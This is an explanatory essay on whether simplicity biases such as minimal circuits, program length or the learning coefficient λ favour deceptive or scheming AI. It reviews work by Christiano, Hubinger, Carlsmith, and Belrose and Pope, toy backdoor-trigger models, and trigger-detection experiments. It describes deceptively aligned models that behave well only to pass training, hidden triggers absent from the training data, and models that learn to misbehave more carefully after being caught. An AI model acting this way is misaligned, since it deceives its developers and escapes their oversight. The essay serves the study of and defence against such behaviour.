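A program of a few lines can compute the parity of a million bits by looping through them and flipping its answer whenever a bit is 1. A circuit has no loops, so it needs a separate copy of the flipping step for each bit after the first. Each copy takes four gates, so the circuit has about four million. Any circuit of two-input gates needs at least 999,999 of them, because every bit affects the answer and each gate combines only two signals into one.

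The gap between the length of a function's shortest program and the size of its smallest circuit can be far wider. A function that takes 20 bits and returns one is a table of about a million answers, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Listing the type and input sources of every gate in a 30,000-gate circuit takes about 940,000 bits, so there are too few circuits of that size to cover all the functions, and most functions need more gates. A short program can go through the tables in order, compare each with every circuit of up to 30,000 gates, and stop at the first table that none of them computes. The program would take an absurdly long time to run, but it defines a function whose smallest circuit has more than 30,000 gates.

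A small circuit guarantees a program that is both fairly short and fast. For example, a circuit of 1,000 gates on 20 inputs can be described in about 22,000 bits and run in 1,000 operations. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) expects learning with minimal circuits to work about as well as learning with shortest programs, except on tasks where the running time is much larger than the description length.

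### Christiano's question

Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". He used the word for a goal-directed process that predicts well because this serves its own ends, and that may stop predicting well when conditions change. He was fairly sure that daemons were a real problem for Solomonoff induction, which he attributed to its unlimited computation. He suspected that the smallest solution to any particular problem would not involve one.

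Suppose a circuit uses 5,000 gates to compute whether to predict well and another 100,000 to make the prediction. The first part always outputs "yes" during training, so replacing it with a constant "yes" gives a smaller circuit that makes the same training predictions. The smaller circuit also no longer has a mechanism that could turn good prediction off. A circuit with a separate block for scheming is therefore never minimal.

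Whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive matters only if the task allows some errors. A circuit that had to be right on every input it would ever receive could do no harm through its answers, whatever it computed internally. Christiano's example, a circuit that predicts a person's behaviour to some level of accuracy, allows rare mistakes.

### Why the intuition is not a proof

Christiano lists two difficulties: nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and the parts of a computation can be tangled together. The extreme case of tangling is cryptographic obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit so that it computes the same function but nobody can work out how. The most natural kind of proof would give an efficient procedure for turning any daemon into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem, but no such procedure could work on an obfuscated daemon. A proof could still show that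 a smaller circuit exists without saying how to build it, but nobody has found such a proof.

A commenter suggested a way around the second difficulty. If every obfuscated circuit has a plain counterpart that is no larger, a recipe for plain daemons would be enough. But the parts of a plain circuit can also be hard to separate, because a minimal circuit saves gates by using the same ones for several purposes. If one planner both works out the daemon's goals and predicts the data, there is no separate 5,000-gate block to cut out.

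With a proof, developers would still have to find a minimal circuit. According to Jacot, as of March 2026 nobody knew whether this problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm did much better than trying every circuit. There are up to 2^1,540 circuits with 20 inputs and 100 gates.

Some tasks seem to require a daemon. Another commenter on Christiano's post imagined a series of games in which a circuit must predict an adversarial opponent's moves. The best predictor may have to contain a model of that opponent. If the opponent knows that only the early games count as training, it can lose them in a way that teaches the circuit a strategy with a strong counter, then use the counter to win later games. One can object that the circuit contains an adversary only because the task required one. The version of the conjecture in *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* therefore covers only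 tasks that can be solved without deception.

### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit that solves a task can probably be deceptive, even when the task is ordinary, because the circuit may itself contain a learning algorithm. He describes each task by its possible situations, the available actions, how actions change the situation, and a reward.

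1. Take a set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". Assume that the smallest circuit with an average reward of at least B first searches for a good policy for the task at hand and then runs it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into a single one. It begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and continues as that task would.
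4. A circuit's expected reward on the combined task is its average reward on the original ones. The smallest circuit that reaches B on the combined task is therefore the same searching circuit.
5. That circuit behaves deceptively whenever the draw gives the bad task. The combined task thus has a deceptive minimal circuit.

As Hubinger notes, the circuit as a whole is in a sense trying to find and run a policy that solves the problem. The harm comes from the policy it finds, since the circuit as a whole has no plan to deceive anyone.

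Because step 1 averages reward over tasks, a circuit can completely fail one of 1,000 equally likely tasks and lose about 0.1% of the total reward. If B were the highest average any circuit could reach, the circuit would have to do as well as possible on every task, and it could only be deceptive in ways that didn't reduce its reward.

A commenter observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it works for any property of a circuit, and that it doesn't need the circuit to perform a search. It shows that there is a single task with a deceptive minimal circuit if and only if there is a set of tasks whose minimal circuit is deceptive on one of them. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, but said he had included the detail about search to make the assumptions plausible. The case for his conclusion therefore depends on the two assumptions.

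### Would the smallest circuit learn?

Rohin Shah doubted the first assumption. He argued that if the smallest circuit omits the reasoning behind deception because the conclusion can be hard-coded, it should omit search for the same reason. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know how to write. It could identify the task and then apply a stored policy or a set of very good heuristics.

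Hubinger answered that a lookup table can be fast, but its size in gates grows with every task, while a learner's does not. Suppose a stored policy takes 1,000 gates, and a learner makes 1,000 search steps of 100,000 gates each. The circuit has to contain every step separately, so the learner takes 100 million gates and is smaller than the table once there are more than 100,000 tasks. That is not many when labelled examples define the task, because each extra bit of data can double the number of possible tasks. Hubinger's own example is finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent. Shah conceded that a table would not work for unlimited inputs, but still expected direct heuristics to beat a general search.

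A compact chess program might also mix lookup with search, storing the answers for common endgames and calculating the rare ones when they arise. But it would search over moves, and Hubinger's argument depends on a search over policies that can return one with a goal of its own.

### Would the inner search find something deceptive?

The second assumption depends on the difference between a small search procedure and a small result. The gate count covers the whole circuit, so minimising it favours a small procedure for finding policies, but nothing makes that procedure select small policies. If the smallest procedure tries short programs first, for example, the policies it finds will have whatever problems short programs have. On Hubinger's account, minimal circuits are therefore only as safe as the fastest ways of training a model.

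The gate count limits the inner policy to some extent. The circuit must have enough gates to run whatever policy it finds, so no policy can use more computation than the circuit provides for the hardest task. On easier tasks the same gates are still present, and a policy could use them to scheme without adding any gates.

By 2021 Christiano found Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question, but he had not given up on penalising computation. He asked whether the search for a small circuit ever caused deception itself, or whether the cause was always an inner search. If the outer search is safe, one could try to make models use the same kind of search internally. For example, a model might have to persuade a human evaluator to accept a long-range forecast that nobody can check yet. It could get the forecast from an inner search that penalises computation or from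 one that doesn't. Where the two forecasts differ, an evaluator who understands the reason for the penalty will trust the one from the penalised search. Training on the evaluator's judgements would then reward the safer search. Christiano said it was unclear whether this could work in practice. A researcher mentored by Hubinger spent the summer of 2022 looking for priors that pass their guarantees on to inner searches, and reported that almost nothing had worked.

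### How closely this resembles training

Real networks do learn how to learn from their input, as those trained by Grau-Moya and colleagues did. Hubinger also cites a paper by Ortega and colleagues for the claim that such learning can arise without anyone intending it. A commenter replied that the paper's proof concerns equivalent ways of generating data and doesn't cover models that search, and Hubinger agreed about the proof. Learning from context can consist of updating a few estimates, so it is weak evidence that a network searches over policies.

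Ordinary training also doesn't select for minimal circuits. The architecture fixes the number of operations in advance, and gradient descent favours small weights, if it favours anything. One critic of Hubinger's premise thinks a similar construction would work for small weights, but denies that search is the most economical method for the tasks and architectures in current use. Hubinger considers the construction natural because it requires only an environment varied enough to include some learning problems, and many realistic environments could be. Christiano thought his own question had little direct importance because almost all realistic training has a strong bias towards simplicity, for example through weight sharing, where one weight is used in many places.

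### Does λ count gates or program length?

Weight sharing is also central to a suggestion in the early sketch by Bushnaq that Murfet criticised. Bushnaq proposed that the learning coefficient λ is related to circuit complexity in a network that processes its input in a single pass. In a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, or in a transformer that reads back its own output, λ would be related to program length instead. Bushnaq has since said the sketch contained many mistakes. Its replacement, *From SLT to AIT*, leaves the equivalence between networks and programs as a pair of conjectures.

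Parity shows why the suggestion is attractive. A block with two smooth hidden units and nine weights can combine two bits. A recurrent network can reuse this block for every bit, so λ is at most 4.5 however long the input is. A network with a separate block for each step needs 999 of them for 1,000 bits, which raises the upper limit on λ to about 4,500. Both networks perform the same operations, but the recurrent network's limit counts the block once, as a program's length counts the body of a loop, while the other network's limit counts every copy, as a circuit's size does.

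The important difference, however, is whether weights are shared, and many single-pass networks share them. An image network may slide one filter of nine weights over a million positions. That takes nine million multiplications, but the filter adds at most 4.5 to λ. A transformer uses the same weights for every token in its context but different weights in each layer. A single pass therefore resembles a program that loops over positions but has to write out each layer separately.

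Even without sharing, λ depends on how many directions in weight space affect the training loss, not on how many operations the network performs. Suppose the training distribution contains only 100 distinct inputs, the loss is the squared error, and small changes to the weights can shift the 100 answers independently. Near any exact solution of this kind, the loss behaves like a sum of 100 squares, so the local λ is 50 whether the solution performs 200 operations or 200,000.

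The two measures also differ in how they treat redundancy. A minimal circuit has no redundant gates, because replacing a gate that never affects an answer with a constant would make the circuit smaller. A solution with a low λ may have many redundant components, since error correction adds components while making individual weights matter less. Murfet accepts a rigorous link between λ and description length where the loss is locally a sum of squares, because λ is then half the number of values one has to specify. But in general, he told AXRP, "short is not necessarily better, degenerate is better". He thinks the worries that Christiano and Hubinger derive from description length may still be justified, but by a different argument.

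### What happens to the two arguments under λ

Christiano's intuition is much weaker when λ replaces the gate count. Replacing the scheming block with a constant "yes" always removes the 5,000 gates, but it lowers λ only if small changes to the block's weights would have raised the training loss. If the block's output is far from the hard threshold that turns it into a yes or no, small changes have no effect and the block adds nothing to λ. The block does still reduce the volume. If only a fraction 2^(−40) of its settings output yes throughout training, the reduction is 40 bits, but this only changes the constant factor and doesn't grow with the data.

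Hubinger's construction, by contrast, carries over almost unchanged. The loss on the combined task is the average of the separate losses, so a solution that minimises λ for the whole set also minimises it for the combined task. Sharing weights makes the first assumption easier to satisfy. In the earlier example, a recurrent network could reuse one search step's weights for all 1,000 steps. If each operation in that step and in the stored policies needs about one weight that matters, the learner has the lower λ beyond about 100 tasks instead of 100,000. It is still an open question whether the learner's search would return a deceptive policy.

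A different property of the weights is provably connected to circuit size. For residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total, Jacot defines R as the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each multiplied by a measure of how strongly it affects the output. One can remove all but about R²/ε² of the connections while changing the output by at most ε, leaving a circuit of roughly that size. Conversely, if small circuits approximate a function well and the function varies smoothly enough, some residual network with a small R also approximates it closely.

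The theorem covers functions whose circuit size grows faster than 1/ε² as the permitted error ε shrinks. Jacot estimates that for language models circuit size grows like 1/ε^18, so halving the error would take about 260,000 times as many gates. Jacot hopes to prove that gradient descent can minimise a quantity of this kind, but has not yet.

Even then, the guarantee would be too loose for Christiano's purpose. A network with the smallest R may correspond to a circuit as large as the square of the minimum size. If the honest circuit has 100,000 gates, the guarantee allows up to ten billion, so it would not rule out the deceptive circuit in the example, which had only 105,000.

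## Simplicity arguments about deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model and an honest one can give the same answers throughout training, so which one a developer gets depends on inductive bias, not the training data. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger describes a classifier trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the network classifies by colour rather than form, although both rules fit the training data. Hubinger argues that a bias towards simplicity would favour deceptive models, because a simple goal plus general reasoning may take fewer bits to specify than a detailed copy of what people want.

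### Hubinger's comparison

Hubinger assumes that training is so demanding that any successful model fully understands what its developers want. He compares three kinds of model that turn this understanding into good behaviour, using an analogy with people who follow the Bible:

- An internally aligned model has its own copy of the developers' objective, like Christ, who wants what God wants.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the objective, like Luther, who studies the Bible to find out what to do.
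- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and behaves well to get through training, like Pascal, who obeys for fear of punishment.

Hubinger counts essentially one Christ. He counts several Luthers, because more than one pointer leads to the right behaviour, and a huge number of Pascals, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training.

He then compares the lengths of the models' descriptions. Each model needs a picture of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. The first two are much the same in all three models, so the difference in length comes from the goal. A full copy of the objective gets longer as the objective gets more complex, while a deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal. It works out what its trainers want while it runs, which takes time that a speed prior would penalise but adds nothing to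 the description. For a complex enough objective, the deceptive model therefore has the shortest description.

Hubinger's best guess is that gradient descent produces deceptive models by default, but he does not know how strong the bias toward deception is. Training several models might be enough to overcome a bias of 10 bits, but developers might have to redesign training if it is 10,000 bits.

### Counting goals and measuring their complexity

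Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates about a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a scheming model, if the model has goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme. Part of his argument is that a wide variety of goals would motivate scheming, but he warns against confusing the number of such goals with their simplicity.

Suppose a model stores its goal in 30 bits, and every setting of those bits is a different goal. One setting is the intended goal, and one in a thousand would motivate scheming. A random setting is about a million times as likely to produce a schemer as an honest model, even though no schemer is simpler than the honest model. Now suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to describe and the simplest scheming goal takes 10 bits. Under a prior based on program length, that single schemer is about a million times as likely as the honest model.

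The simplicity argument and the counting argument can coincide. The researcher Steven Byrnes calls them two sides of the same coin, because a program that contains "the goal is" and leaves the rest to chance is shorter than one that adds "helpfulness". The counting argument counts the possible values of the bits that the shorter program leaves free.

The size of the effect in a network depends on what "simple" means. Hubinger means the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm as code. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses. This avoids choosing a programming language, and any parameters the network saves can improve its performance elsewhere.

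His estimate starts with a network of a trillion parameters. If 1% of them store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty", each concept takes at most about a million parameters. But a schemer saves almost none of these, because it also has to understand honesty to pass as honest. It can save only on the pointer that turns a concept into a goal. If the network has 2^50 concepts, a pointer needs about 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network's total.

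Such a small share hardly matters if simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses. But for a Bayesian learner, a 50-bit advantage multiplies the odds by about 10^15, regardless of the size of the rest of the network. Carlsmith's figure therefore implies a small advantage only under his account of why simplicity matters.

Carlsmith has other doubts. A schemer may need extra parameters to reason about when to behave well. The training objective may also be simple, and Hubinger himself has suggested, with co-authors, that predicting the next token is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Finally, a strong bias towards simple goals would have odd results. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training models to get gold coins should produce models that try to maximise hydrogen instead.

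### Would the same count predict overfitting?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks will fail to generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Almost all of these functions get nearly all the remaining problems wrong, but the trained network generalised.

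Networks can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on everything else. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this and found them close to the ones that ordinary training reaches. Belrose and Pope conclude that one cannot assume that every possibility is equally likely. They also doubt that a network would represent its goal in a separate component, because a system specialised for its task is usually more efficient. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

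Hubinger answered that we should count programs or parameter settings, not functions. Suppose that the data are points on a line and that, as in Bushnaq's setting, all programs are 100 bits long. If drawing the line takes 20 bits, 2^80 programs draw it. A program that stores the points might take 70 bits and use the other 30 to set its output everywhere else. There are then about a billion memorising functions and only one line, but the programs for the line outnumber the memorising programs by 2^50 to one.

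This answers the overfitting example but doesn't establish that schemers are common. That would also require counting the parameter settings behind honest models, and a network's symmetries alone turn one honest setting into infinitely many. Hubinger accepts a count over parameters in principle but thinks nobody understands the parameter space well enough to carry it out. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a similar condition in the general form of the argument, which holds only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome.

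One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes thinks such agents could not scheme, so most wrong goals made them play worse. An agent capable of scheming would play well whatever its goal.

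### A trigger that never fires in training

A toy model shows what happens to the argument when λ replaces program length. Let a network compute

f(x) = h(x, w) + a × g(x)

where h is an honest function that fits the data, and the trigger term g is zero on every training input. With a = 0 the network is honest everywhere. With a = 1 it behaves differently when a trigger appears.

The training loss does not depend on a, so the same values of w give a loss below ε whatever a is, and λ is the same at a = 0 and a = 1. A program for the honest function can leave out g, which a program for the other function has to include. If describing the trigger takes 200 bits, the Solomonoff prior favours the honest function by a factor of 2^200.

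The training path and the prior over a then determine which value of a is chosen. If the prior is a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the density at a = 1 is 61% of the density at a = 0, and more trigger-free data doesn't change that ratio. Gradient descent leaves a at its initial value because the gradient with respect to a is zero. Weight decay would slowly shrink a, to about 5% of its initial value after 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1.

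A trigger raises λ if training has to keep it from firing. Suppose that the term also responds to 20 ordinary features of the training inputs, each with its own weight. With a = 1, all 20 weights must be zero to prevent errors, which adds 10 to λ. With a = 0, the weights can take any value and only a itself is constrained, which adds 1/2. At a million examples, the difference favours the honest solution (a = 0) by about 190 bits. But a trigger that stays far below its threshold in training adds nothing to λ, like the scheming block in the minimal-circuit example.

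### What a worst-case measure adds

Bushnaq's worst-case volume includes only settings that give nearly the same output on every possible input, so it does depend on a. In the simplest version of the toy model, this doesn't change the comparison, since a must be close to 0 in one case and close to 1 in the other.

The difference appears when the trigger has its own weights. Suppose 20 weights determine the responses to 20 triggers, and a and all the weights are uniform between −2 and 2. If a = 0, the 20 weights can take any value. If a = 1 and the responses have to match a particular pattern, each weight has to produce the right response. In a classifier like the earlier one-weight example, at a tolerance of 0.001, the worst-case measure C is roughly 200 bits higher when a = 1 than when a = 0.

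Trigger-free data leave the prior over a and the 20 weights unchanged, so this volume also gives the posterior odds between the two functions. The honest function is about 2^200 times as likely as that particular pattern of responses. However, there are a vast number of other patterns, and in about 97% of the settings at least one trigger shifts the output by more than 0.1. Although the honest function is by far the most likely individual function, the learner will probably not be honest on all the triggers.

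Hubinger's count has the same structure as the toy model's, but the toy model makes the conclusion too easy to reach. It gives the triggers separate weights, so nothing the network learns in training can carry over to them. Real networks use many of the same weights for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is why Belrose and Pope's addition network could generalise. A random shift in the output is also very different from a competent plan to deceive.

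### A trigger that fires rarely

Suppose the trigger appears in one training example in a million, with the honest answer as its label. With suitable scaling, the divergence K rises by a²/1,000,000. Then a = 1 no longer fits the data exactly, and λ at a = 0 rises by 1/2 because the data now constrain a.

The effect is weak until there are enough examples for the trigger to appear. The weight of a = 1 relative to a = 0 falls by a factor of only about 2.7 after a million examples, but by about 10^43 after 100 million. With enough data, even very rare examples can therefore make a Bayesian learner remove a fixed trigger.

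A deceptive model's trigger can change. Hubinger expects that if developers catch a model misbehaving in a staged test and retrain it, the model will probably become more careful about when to misbehave. The new trigger would again be absent from the training data.

### A free goal lowers λ

λ can be lower for a deceptive model than for an honest one because of the weights that store the model's goal. On Hubinger's account, a deceptive model performs equally well in training whatever its long-term goal is. The weights that store this goal can then vary without affecting the loss, so they add nothing to λ. An honest model's goal affects its behaviour. If the goal takes 50 weights to store and small changes to each affect the loss, they add 25 to λ, which is about 750 bits at a billion examples.

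This is a version of the counting argument that uses volume instead of a list of goals. It doesn't predict that the schemer's goal will be simple. A simple goal like "maximise hydrogen" has no advantage over a complicated one, since neither affects the training loss.

But the advantage could easily disappear. If the schemer's reasoning about why it should behave well uses another 50 weights that matter, the two models have the same λ. An honest goal might also have a safety margin like the silent trigger's, in which case the weights that encode it would affect the constant factor instead of λ. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest.

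### When a simpler solution fits slightly worse

The misaligned shortcuts discussed earlier, which get unusual cases wrong, are a danger without any scheming. The position paper that describes them, *You Are What You Eat*, by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, also gives a condition for when they win. If Δλ is the difference in λ and Δℓ is the difference in loss per example, a Bayesian learner prefers the shortcut as long as

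n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

If the shortcut's λ is lower by 100 and its loss is higher by 0.0001, the learner favors the shortcut until it has seen about 17 million examples. The learner can therefore arrive at a simplified version of the developers' specification even when the specification is perfect. The paper adds that compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot could make the problem worse, because compression also trades accuracy for simplicity.

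The condition applies to real training only if training resembles Bayesian learning as the data accumulate, which the parity results show can fail.

### Experiments with hidden mechanisms

No published experiment appears to compare λ in otherwise similar models with and without a planted trigger or hidden goal, though the closest results address parts of the question.

*Patterning* tests whether λ affects the choice between two solutions that fit equally well. The researchers trained transformers to recognise correctly nested strings of brackets. The training set left out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The researchers then added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. This raised the estimated λ of the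 networks that checked nesting and hardly changed it for those that compared counts. When they trained 100 new networks on this mixture, all of them learned to compare counts.

A second mixture was meant to raise λ for the solution that compares the numbers. Instead, it lowered λ for both solutions, but more for the one that checks the nesting. Average accuracy on the strings missing from training rose from 31% to 50%. Both shifts were in the direction that the relative values of λ predicted. But the added strings also changed the gradients throughout training, so the experiment doesn't isolate λ as the cause, and neither solution involves a goal.

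In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of examples. They varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions, but found no strong case of a better-aligned model with a similar or lower training loss. Such models may still exist, and the comparison did not involve λ.

Work on planted triggers supports the toy model's picture of flat directions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) used SGLD, the sampler behind the usual estimates of λ, to vary a trained network's weights slightly and record how the loss on a suspect input moved with the loss on a small set of trusted inputs. The losses on normal inputs tended to rise and fall together, while the loss on an input with a trigger followed them less closely. In language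 models, this method separated inputs with triggers from normal ones with a score of at least 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Keenan and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in directions where the loss on normal inputs is flat, since it would otherwise damage normal performance. The parameter a in the toy model is such a direction. Their method needs an input that sets off the trigger, so it can detect a hidden mechanism when it is active but cannot rule one out from normal inputs alone.
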